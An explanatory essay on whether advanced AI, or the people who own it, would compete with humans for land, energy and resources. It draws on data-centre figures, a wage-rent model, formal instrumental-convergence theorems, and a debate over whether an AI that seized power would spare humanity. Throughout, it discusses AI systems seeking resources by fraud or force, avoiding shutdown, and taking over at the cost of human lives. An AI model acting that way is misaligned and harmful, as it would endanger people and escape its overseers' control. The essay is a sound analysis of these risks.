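# Whether advanced AI would compete with humans for land, energy and resources

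## The question and the ideas it needs

People and machines both need land, energy and materials. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would compete with people for them, and about how people would fare if it did. Advanced AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that, with robots, can do every kind of work people do, at least as well as they can. It does not exist yet, but today's AI already uses some land that used to grow food.

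One such place is Richland Parish, a rural county in north-east Louisiana, where Meta is building one of the world's largest data centres. The first 2,250 acres were a former farm site, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized*. Goldman (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*, cited several unnamed sources in reporting that Meta then bought about 1,400 acres next door from a local landowner. Meta declined to comment. The local radio station KPEL 96.5 reported that the new land was corn and soybean fields.

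Those fields cover about 570 hectares, enough for some 3,000 people at the world's average use of cropland per person. They are now part of a campus that will hold 5 gigawatts of computing equipment, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, and Meta's agreement with the local power company will fund seven new gas-fired plants. At full load, the equipment would use as much power as about 50 million people get from food. The state expects the site to support about 1,000 permanent jobs.

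The landowner presumably sold because Meta offered more than the land would earn from corn and soybeans. One such sale makes no difference to the world's food supply, but decades of sales to buyers who could outbid almost anyone might affect it.

### Two forms of competition

In Louisiana, people own the AI and want land for it because they expect it to earn money. If the owners of compute (the chips and machines that run AI) can make more from a field or a megawatt than a farmer or a household can, they will outbid them for it. This can happen without anyone wishing harm and without the AI wanting anything.

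*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion post by the economist Noah Smith, argues that the economic danger of AI is competition for resources rather than lost jobs. AI owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. Smith gives the Colorado River as a mild precedent, since agribusiness uses most of its water and nearby households sometimes run short. He thinks most governments would step in if lives were at stake, by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI may use.

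The other form of competition does not depend on human owners. An AI system might have aims of its own and acquire resources to pursue them. Even if it did not value land or electricity for their own sake, it would have an instrumental reason to get them, because many large projects go better with more of both. An instrumental reason is a reason to want something because it helps to get something else. A student who wants to become a doctor, for example, has an instrumental reason to want money for tuition. The system might buy what it needed, or it might use fraud or force.

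To a farmer, competition from people who own AI could look the same as competition from an AI system that holds property itself, since in both cases a wealthy bidder wants the field. But if people own the AI, its profits go to people a government can tax, whereas if an AI system holds the property, the profits may reach no one, and the system may have reason to resist the tax. One form can also turn into the other. In Noahpinion, Smith assumes that humans own AI and collect what it earns, and he lists as a separate worry that this might stop being true.

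### What a person needs

The smallest physical need is food energy. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) defines the minimum requirement as the energy that keeps a lightly active person at the lowest acceptable weight for their height, a definition reproduced in Our World in Data's *Minimum dietary energy requirement* (2026). The map in Our World in Data's *Minimum daily requirement of calories, 2021* has a scale from 1,500 to 2,100 kilocalories a day. Using 2,000 kilocalories a day is equivalent to drawing 97 watts continuously, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb.

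Growing that food takes land. The world had about 1,600 million hectares of cropland in 2023, according to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025). That is 0.19 hectares per person, or a plot of roughly 44 metres by 44. Pasture covers twice as much land as crops. A person could live on less than 0.19 hectares of cropland, because that figure is an average of what people use and some of the land grows animal feed, fibre and fuel. Cropland per person has fallen from 0.24 hectares in 2001, while the value of what farmers produce per hectare has risen by more than 60 percent.

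People use far more energy outside their bodies than inside them. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives primary energy supply per person. Primary energy is counted largely as fuel, before power stations and engines turn some of it into waste heat. The right-hand column shows the yearly totals as average rates.

| Place | Gigajoules per person, 2025 | Watts |
|---|---|---|
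| United States | 270.18 | 8,570 |
| World | 72.93 | 2,310 |
| India | 26.71 | 850 |
| Eastern Africa | 4.47 | 140 |

The average person therefore accounts for about 24 times as much energy as a minimal diet contains. The figures cover only commercially traded fuels and leave out firewood that families gather for themselves, so the true figure for Eastern Africa is higher. Even so, the table shows a wide gap between the energy people need to stay alive and the energy that supports a rich country's standard of living. Competition could make people lose much of the energy that supports that standard of living and still leave them enough to survive.

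### What AI needs

AI servers use a lot of electricity in a small space. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, and AI accounted for only part of that.

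The computers also need land. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), put the land footprint of data centres in 2025 at 6,900 square kilometres, according to Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*. That is less than 0.05% of the area of the world's cropland.

Chips give off heat, and many data centres use water to carry it away. Estimates of how much water they use differ by a factor of twenty. *Tech Thirst*, an analysis by Le and Selvaraju for the consultancy Rystad Energy, estimates that data centres consumed 222 billion litres directly for cooling in 2025. The United Nations University figure for the same year is 4.5 trillion litres, according to Aaj TV's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*. Most of the difference is probably water that power stations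 use to generate the data centres' electricity.

AI also needs chips and the metals in and around them. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) lists copper, aluminium, silicon, gallium, rare earths and battery minerals, as well as steel and concrete. Data centres' demand for gallium in 2030 could equal a tenth of today's supply, and China refines 95 percent of the world's gallium.

These needs overlap only partly with human ones. Servers need gallium rather than wheat, but the field that grows the wheat can hold servers or solar panels, and the gas used to make fertiliser can generate electricity. People and AI would therefore compete for land, energy and water well before they competed for finished goods.

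### Wages, rent and subsistence

A made-up farm can show how such rivalry affects people's incomes. The farm has one field, and its owner hires equally productive workers. The harvest is measured in sacks of grain per year.

| Workers | Harvest | Added by the last worker | Total wages | Left for the landowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 160 | 60 | 120 | 40 |
| 3 | 190 | 30 | 90 | 100 |
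| 4 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 160 |

A farm's land is a fixed resource, an input that investment cannot increase. As the farm adds workers, each has less land to work with, so each new worker adds less to the harvest.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output that one more unit of it adds. With three workers on the farm, the marginal product of labour is 30 sacks.

In a competitive market, the wage equals the worker's marginal product. The owner would lose 30 sacks if any one of the three workers left, so the owner will pay each of them up to 30 sacks, and competition from other employers will push the wage up to that level.

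Rent is the income paid for the use of a fixed resource. After paying three workers, the owner keeps 100 sacks as rent for the field.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use you give up. A Kentucky family turned down $26 million for farmland that a developer wanted for a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kentucky family snubs $26 million offer to convert their farmland*. The opportunity cost of continuing to farm was $26 million, even though the family paid nothing to do so.

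The subsistence wage is the lowest wage a person can survive on. Say it is 20 sacks on this farm, enough for food, fuel and clothing.

If the fourth worker is a machine that does the same job as the other three, the harvest rises from 190 to 200 sacks. The wage falls from 30 to 10, half of what a person needs, and the rent climbs from 100 to 160. If all the workers were people, a wage of 10 could not last, because some would die or leave and the wage would rise for the rest. Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that machines remove this lower limit on wages. A machine stays in use as long as its wage covers its energy and upkeep, which may cost less than a person's food.

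The farm example leaves out new technology, which is a serious omission. Better tools and methods raise every worker's marginal product, and over the past two centuries they have raised it faster than the growing number of workers has lowered it. The example shows what happens if that stops, or if machines multiply faster than methods improve.

It also matters whether the supply of a scarce input is fixed. The IEA reports a shortage of the memory chips that AI uses and a scramble for gas turbines and grid connections. More factories and power lines can relieve those shortages within some years, but no amount of building will increase the Earth's surface or the sunlight that reaches it. Some metals fall in between. Refiners obtain gallium mainly as a by-product of zinc and aluminium, according to the IEA's work on critical minerals, so a higher gallium price brings little extra supply.

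### Why a low wage need not mean hunger

Suppose the three workers own the field together. Before the machine arrives, they receive 90 sacks in wages and 100 in rent. Afterwards they receive 30 in wages and 160 in rent. Their total is 190 both times, and the extra 10 sacks go to whoever owns the machine. A worker who owns no part of the field drops from 30 sacks to 10, so how much a worker loses when wages fall depends on whether they also own land.

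Epoch AI's essay puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three. It distinguishes this from a forecast about welfare, because people could also live on dividends, government support or charity. Many people already live without a wage, including children supported by their parents and retired people living on pensions and savings.

Each of these sources of income depends on something a wage does not. Property helps only people who already own it when wages fall, and only while courts and police uphold their title. The Kentucky family could refuse an offer for their land because they owned it, whereas a tenant would have had no say. Public transfers require a government that can tax the new wealth and wants to share it, and gifts require someone willing to give.

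The cost of subsistence changes over time. A healthy diet cost an average of 4.28 dollars per person per day in 2025, adjusted for what a dollar buys in each country, up from an earlier figure of 3.44, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). Bare survival costs less, because that diet covers most nutrients as well as energy. If AI's owners bid up the price of farmland, the cost of subsistence would rise, and a pension or public payment fixed in money could then fall below it.

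### What is in dispute

AI in late 2026 is not yet advanced AI. The strongest systems write software, solve research-level math problems and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, but they cannot do every kind of work and are weakest at physical work. The IEA reports that the major providers' active users tripled in a year.

Whether more capable successors would leave people short of what they need depends on three questions. The first is whether advanced AI or its owners would have any reason to compete with people, given how much land, energy and material exists on Earth and in space.

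The second concerns work. People who lose a job to a machine are redeployable if they can find other work that pays enough to live on. Displaced workers have often found such work, and many economists expect this to continue. Does this always happen, or did it depend on some tasks being beyond what machines could do?

The third question is whether, if wages do fail, people could rely on the generosity of wealth holders for as long as they needed it. Most income would then go to these wealth holders, meaning the people, firms, foundations and possibly AI systems that own the capital and resources producing it. Everyone without enough property would depend on what the wealth holders chose to give or what a government could make them give.

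## Why an AI with aims of its own would want more resources

Here, an AI system has an aim if it chooses the actions it predicts will best bring about some outcome. It doesn't need to feel anything to have an aim in this sense. A chess program, for example, aims to win.

With more energy and matter, an AI is more likely to succeed, or can achieve more, whether it aims to design drugs, prove theorems or make paperclips. So we can predict that a system will have an instrumental reason to acquire them without knowing anything about its aim.

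In an early version of this argument, *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected advanced systems to have drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, so that even a system with a harmless goal could do harm unless engineers designed it carefully. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea in a 2012 paper and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and calls it instrumental convergence because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi. Pi has no last digit, and more computers can calculate more digits, so the AI would always have a reason to acquire more computers.

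Bostrom also argued that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. If that is right, high intelligence alone would not guarantee that an AI cares about people.

Critics mostly accept that resources would help an AI, but they dispute whether it would pursue them, and how far. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money serves many of a person's goals, but this does not mean the person would rob a bank if they could get away with it, since they may also care about other people and the rule of law. An agent that does pursue resources may stop long before anyone else runs short.

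### How the price decides

Suppose a machine has enough steel and power to make 100 paperclips, and a site next to it has enough for a million. If the machine tries to get the site and fails, it loses everything and makes none. Let p be the chance of failure.

If the machine wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally, trying for 1,000,000 is better than a certain 100 unless the chance of failing and getting none is above 99.99%. At exactly 99.99%, the attempt would yield 100 paperclips on average, the same as the certain option.

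Now suppose the machine wants 100 paperclips, places no value on extra ones, and is already 99.9% sure of making them. Even if the site made success certain, the machine's chance would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, so the attempt is worth making only if p is below 0.1%.

| Aim | Without the site | With the site | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 100 paperclips | 1,000,000 paperclips | 99.99% |
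| 100 paperclips, nearly assured | 99.9% chance | 100% chance | 0.1% |
| 100 paperclips, in doubt | 60% chance | 100% chance | 40% |

Limiting the aim therefore reduces how much the machine will give up or risk for more resources, often by a great deal, but not to zero. Even the machine that is 99.9% sure would take the site if it were free and safe to take. The last row shows that a limited aim can still justify large risks when it is hard to achieve.

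Gathering resources can have drawbacks besides risk. Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so gathering resources first would only delay the delivery.

People use locks, laws and courts to make taking things harder and riskier. These drawbacks might be smaller for a more capable system, so the same aim could lead it to behave differently. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says that drawbacks shrink with intelligence is assuming something about the agent's desires. The objection is fair for lost time, which some agents would not mind. It is less convincing for the chance of failure, which skill reduces whatever the agent wants.

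### What the formal models prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents the model that comes closest to competition for land. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Some actions yield new resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and always finds the plan with the highest total score.

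Suppose people live in a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score, and the agent can do something there that returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if resources from that region would let the agent reach a higher score elsewhere than it could without extra resources, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

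The theorem also covers an agent that cares about the region to some extent. If Δ is the most that the region's state can change the agent's score, every optimal plan still takes resources there whenever U > u + Δ. For example, an agent that could score 100 without the region's resources (u) and 130 with them (U) would take them even if the region's state could change its score by 20 points. If the region's state could change its score by 40 points, the theorem would not show whether the agent would take them.

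"Takes resources" means at least one action that yields something new, which might be a single solar panel. The more alarming result, in which the agent strips a region bare, comes from a toy example. Each region is a row of symbols, each of them 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the symbol into an X, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least as many 0s as there are symbols in the region it doesn't care about, every optimal plan burns all of that region's symbols, or all but one.

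The agent also interferes with regions it cares about. It turns the symbols there into 1s or burns them, regardless of the arrangement the inhabitants would have preferred.

Limited aims weaken the result. If the score is the chance of making 100 paperclips, the machine that is almost certain to succeed has u = 0.999, and U cannot exceed 1. Any concern for the region worth 0.001 or more then removes the guarantee that the machine will take resources there. The model also assumes an agent that always finds the best plan and is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems must rely on approximations, and that their model cannot be used to predict when such a system would start to behave this way.

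*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a result about options rather than resources. Its agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows the best possible policy. Suppose the agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places where it can stay for good. If the three end points are given rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the highest reward lies in the room in four of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in those four. The paper proves more generally that when one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

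They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A place in a room where the agent can stay put or move to a second place and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

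None of this mentions land or electricity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that value the future almost as much as the present would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad's main objection is that counting arrangements does not show how likely training is to produce them. Even if four of six arrangements favour avoiding shutdown, training is not necessarily twice as likely to produce one of those four. A person who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and listing more crimes does not make the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as ones in which it counts sheep. By the same counting, most agents should then choose to count sheep for ever. Someone could reply that a clever agent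 would see all these states as much the same, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

Turner and colleagues note that arbitrary rewards are a poor guide to real systems because designers try to specify good ones, but they add that rewards that avoid the problem may be hard to specify.

### If the aims were random

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general model. The agent makes a series of choices that end in one of several outcomes, and its ranking of those outcomes is random. At any point it can bring about certain probability distributions over outcomes, which Tarsney calls lotteries. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first position. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain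 to choose the position with the larger set.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute come close to this last case, because they help with whatever an agent attempts. But real choices seldom meet the conditions, because getting more of one thing usually means giving up another. Whether an agent would make that trade can depend on what it wants.

Which of two options gives an agent more power can depend on the agent's aims. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome would choose the first option, because it guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a five-in-six chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome would choose the second,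 because it raises the chance of that outcome to a half, while the first raises it only to a third.

Gallow reaches a more sceptical result by letting the agent care about how it gets what it wants as well as what it ends up with. An AI that loves calculating pi might dislike stopping to collect computers. If such desires are random, the agent is equally likely to prefer either option in any one-off choice between two acts, including a choice between acquiring resources and leaving them alone.

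Gallow finds that an agent with random desires tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or allow more choices later. The preference for later choices can work against gaining resources or surviving. In Gallow's example, an agent can play Russian roulette again each time it survives. Playing gives it more possible choices than taking a safe exit, so an agent with random desires leans towards playing.

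Other philosophers also question the argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, doubts that the leading accounts of promoting a goal can support the claim that agents with different goals would converge on dangerous behavior. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent has less reason to stockpile resources for a goal it may later drop.

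Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that extra means are useful when an agent gives up nothing to get them, and that having to give something up can change its choice. Tarsney thinks an agent we know nothing about is as likely to want power for its own sake as to dislike having it, so the usefulness of power could still lead the agent to seek it.

Companies train AI systems to get results that customers will pay for, and resources help with most of those results. Companies also try to train the systems to show restraint. Proofs about random aims cannot show which influence will be stronger, because companies do not pick aims at random.

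### Aims with limits

Many aims come to an end. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that a system fetching coffee has reason to survive only until the coffee arrives. A short deadline also makes most investments pointless. For example, a solar farm that takes years to repay its cost is no use to an agent whose task ends tomorrow.

Limiting an AI's goals to one place gives less protection. An AI that cares only about one greenhouse might still want a power station in another county to heat it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent takes resources from a region it does not care about to improve one that it does.

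In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that developers would not be content with undemanding systems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen start-ups would continue. Customers want hard problems solved, and training on hard problems tends to produce persistence.

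This is a good reason to expect ambitious systems, at least while governments allow them. It is a weaker reason to expect aims without limits, since a company may want something that can be finished, such as a cure for a cancer. Still, a finite task can be very hard, and the machine that was only 60% sure of its 100 paperclips would run a 40% risk of losing everything.

Yudkowsky also argues that a lazy AI might build one that is not lazy. An agent that accepts any plan above some threshold could accept a plan to build a tireless assistant, and that may be the easiest way to get the job done. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point about agents that settle for "good enough". But such an agent has many acceptable plans, and the argument does not show that it would choose this one. If a new assistant might escape control and undermine the original aim, the machine that is already 99.9%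 sure of success would have to estimate that risk at below 0.1% before building one.

Training might also leave an AI with many aims. Suppose it has a hundred, and more energy would always help it achieve one of them a little better. Yudkowsky concludes that the system would still want energy after the other 99 were satisfied. That follows if none of the other aims is affected by where the energy comes from. But any that concern people's welfare may count against taking it, just as Thorstad's other values count against robbing a bank. Yudkowsky expects training to favour open-ended aims because they are simpler than aims with built-in limits on space, time and effort. This is a conjecture about how training works, and his essay includes no measurements to support it.

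### Evidence from trained systems

Some simple systems have gathered more than they needed. Thorstad describes an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022 to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The same year, Shah and colleagues reported on an agent that learned to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. In new surroundings, it kept cutting as fast as it could and destroyed the forest.

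These cases resemble the behavior described in the instrumental argument, but they have a different cause. The agent didn't collect keys just to open chests, as that argument would have it, but collected keys it had no use for, because training had made collecting them a goal in itself. An AI could therefore come to compete for resources because having them went along with success in training, even if it never worked out that they were useful.

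Thorstad doubts that such mistakes carry over to systems with much broader training. As an informal check, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since surpassed, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it replied that it would not, because its goal was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

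This shows that the model could recognise an atrocity when someone described one. It is weak evidence about resource-seeking, because the model had no access to resources and Thorstad named the harmful plan in the question. By contrast, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a finding that language models expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. Stated desires and polite refusals don't reliably show what a system does when it has a task to finish.

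A more direct test would give a model a task it could complete with the resources it had, make extra computing power or money available, and vary how much the model had to risk or give up to take it. The result would show roughly where the model belongs in the paperclip table. A model that took the extra only when it had nothing to lose would compete very differently from one that took it at almost any risk.

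Even a good test result would be limited evidence about far stronger systems. A system that leaves resources alone may have no use for them, or may expect to fail if it tries to take them. Yudkowsky makes this point about people, arguing that someone with no wish to rule the world has usually never had the chance. Tarsney's analysis suggests that having the chance matters a great deal. If an AI had a good prospect of near-total control, most aims would give it reason to try, unless it already expected a very good outcome or the drawbacks of trying were too great. If it were one of many rivals, none of which could hope for such control, we could predict much less about its behavior from the usefulness of power. We can test today's models only in conditions like this second case.

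## Whether the size of the solar system would spare the Earth

The Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and Mercury alone contains more rock and metal than the Earth's whole crust. So an AI that wanted as much energy and matter as it could get, for the reasons in the previous section, could take nearly everything in the solar system and leave the Earth alone. This argument is popular with people who want AI development to go faster. It depends only on the Earth having too little to be worth taking, so it would apply even to an AI that wasn't kind.

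### What the Arnault comparison refutes

In 2024 Yudkowsky answered by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, who owns much of the luxury-goods company LVMH and had about $170 billion. $77 is about the same fraction of that fortune as the Earth receives of the Sun's light, yet Arnault does not send $77 to a stranger merely because he would hardly miss it. Similarly, an AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. If it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would have slightly less energy for its other goals, and the small size of that loss would not by itself be a reason to leave the gap.

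Sparing the Earth would mean giving up more sunlight than the $77 comparison allows for. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and the Earth receives light from the Sun's whole face, so the beam converging on the Earth is still about 860,000 kilometres across at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Collectors there would need to leave a gap that wide, covering about 14 millionths of the area of the sphere around the Sun, and most of the light going through it would miss the Earth. The equivalent for Arnault is $2.3 million. A second layer of collectors further out could catch most of the stray light and bring the figure back towards $77.

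Yudkowsky claims only that the comparison refutes the step from "the solar system is large" to "an AI would have no use for the Earth". It does not show that Arnault never gives money away, or that an AI would never spare anyone. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and an AI that wanted people to live could easily spare the Earth, so the outcome in both cases depends almost entirely on what each one wants.

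Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to live, keeping them alive would not require a large solar system. All eight billion human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that strikes the Earth.

A minimal diet for everyone provides about 800 gigawatts. If each square metre of the world's cropland receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight, farming uses about 3,200 terawatts, or 4,000 times as much. An AI that set aside only 800 gigawatts for people would therefore have to make their food without growing crops in fields.

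### If an AI cared a little

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), a post by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI might spare humanity even if it cared about people only slightly. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI's preferences may be just as varied. Sparing people would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for them to live or die would decide the matter.

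Ryan Greenblatt develops the estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Keeping people alive would mainly cause delay, because industry would have to grow a little more slowly or carefully. Greenblatt expects the delay to be less than a month, and very probably less than a year. Distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, but this takes billions of years, so with a short delay the AI would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually get.

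Whether a large universe makes people safer depends on how an AI values them. An AI that had the Sun's whole output and set aside a billionth of it for people would leave them about 380,000 terawatts, more than twice the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Suppose instead that the AI values people's survival as much as what it could do with 1,000 terawatts, and that extra energy is always worth the same to it. It would then not give up the Earth's 174,000 terawatts of sunlight for people, however much energy it had elsewhere. Arnault would hardly notice $77 because another dollar means little to someone so rich, but extra energy might not lose its value to an AI in the same way.

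Soares replied to Christiano that the post was about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could use both the Sun and the Earth's living things. Soares recalled, without having checked, that burning the plants and animals on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as that land receives from a day's sunlight. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would bring forward about ten days' worth of sunlight, which is still a gain, though a very small one by Christiano's reckoning. An indifferent AI might also remove people because they could build a rival to it. Christiano thinks that a very powerful AI could guard against this very easily.

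Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it would replace humans with a version it liked better. He and Yudkowsky expand on this in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and that an AI that wanted to preserve people might edit them too. It might also grant every wish, including a wish for everyone to die, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out survival, but in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say it is overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone.

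The examples show that an AI's concern for people can go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would. Today's systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and what they would hate, so their idea of helping someone is unlikely to be random. Whether that idea would stay intact in a far more capable system depends on its training, not on the size of the solar system.

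Slight concern for people could also fail to protect them for reasons unrelated to what exactly the AI cares about. Redwood Research lists three: the AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters, several AIs might be racing each other, or the AI might never get round to a very low priority. Greenblatt notes that an AI could also save people without preserving the Earth, by keeping them alive in a shelter while it boils the oceans, and that this would take fewer resources than preserving the planet.

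Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that, if an AI seized power, it would care at least slightly about people, and about a 70% chance that this would be enough to protect them from industrial growth. A reader who accepted the reasoning commented that the chance of any concern was no more than 10 to 15%. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, Greenblatt estimates that about half of all people would die and that the chance of extinction would be 25%. These guesses all assume that a takeover happens, and Greenblatt's earlier guesses in the comments on Soares's post changed by more than a factor of two. Christiano also thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mostly because of fighting or haste.

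### How much energy the Earth can take

Heat from the growth of industry on Earth could cause trouble long before anyone surrounded the Sun. The world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, which is an average of 19 terawatts. The Earth absorbs an average of 240.5 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to Astronomy's *Earth's energy budget is out of balance*, or about 123,000 terawatts over its 510 million square kilometres. That is about 6,500 times what people use, so energy use would have to double nearly 13 times to match it.

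Not all of that gap is room for growth. Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose the extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with a formula that can be written as

ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

T is the present surface temperature (about 288 kelvin), F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs per square metre, and Q is the added heat per square metre. The exponent is one quarter because a surface radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

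If energy use grew 60-fold, it would reach 1,140 terawatts, or 2.2 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is a little under 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the formula gives a warming of about 0.7 °C. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, calculates that the Earth radiates an extra 3.2 watts per square metre for each degree it warms. Dividing 2.2 by 3.2 gives a separate estimate of the warming, which is also about 0.7 °C.

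| Energy use compared with 2025 | Terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 19 | 0.015% | 0.01 °C |
| 60 times | 1,140 | 0.9% | 0.7 °C |
| 550 times | 10,500 | 9% | 6 °C |
| 1,150 times | 22,000 | 18% | 12 °C |
| 6,500 times | 123,000 | 100% | 55 °C |

"Before feedbacks" means the last column leaves out changes the warming would itself cause. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Such feedbacks would probably at least double the 0.7 °C in the long run. The formula also seems to give slightly low results. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to the heat that the United States and western Europe might release in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C, while a climate model had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

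This warming would add to that caused by greenhouse gases. Those gases now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, and energy use 60 times today's would add four-fifths of that amount, even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 6 °C of rapid warming could make ecosystems collapse around the world, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. According to the table, warming would reach those levels after nine or ten doublings of energy use.

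At the 1.7% growth of 2025, the 60-fold increase would take about 240 years. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, at the growth rate of the time, the heat people produced would become comparable with sunlight in less than 200 years. Growth has slowed since then, which puts Budyko's date centuries later. But machines that could build more machines without human labour might reverse the slowdown. If their energy use doubled every year, it would rise from 19 terawatts to more than 1,140 in six years.

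Whether people would suffer first from heat or from a shortage of land depends on the source of the energy. Nuclear power stations need little land, and if fusion works, the heavy hydrogen in the oceans could supply 1,140 terawatts for over 400 million years. With these sources, people could suffer from the heat while most of the land was still free.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because they warm the planet only by absorbing light the Earth would otherwise have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formulas, this extra heat is at most about 30% of the light the panels absorb. But if a square metre of panel produced an average of 50 watts, 1,140 terawatts would require 23 million square kilometres of panels, nearly one and a half times the area of the world's cropland. Some of the panels could be in deserts or at sea, but a solar-powered economy on this scale would probably compete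 with people for land before its heat became dangerous.

Data centres are nowhere near either limit, since they accounted for only about 0.3% of the world's energy use in 2025.

### Why the Earth comes first

Starting from 19 terawatts, energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's whole output. If the growth took place on Earth, the first six doublings would cause the 0.7 °C of warming, and the thirteenth would produce more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Although the Earth's resources are a tiny fraction of what a growing industry could eventually have, they are almost all it has at the start. The mines, chip factories and power stations are all on Earth, and every machine sent to Mercury has to come from them.

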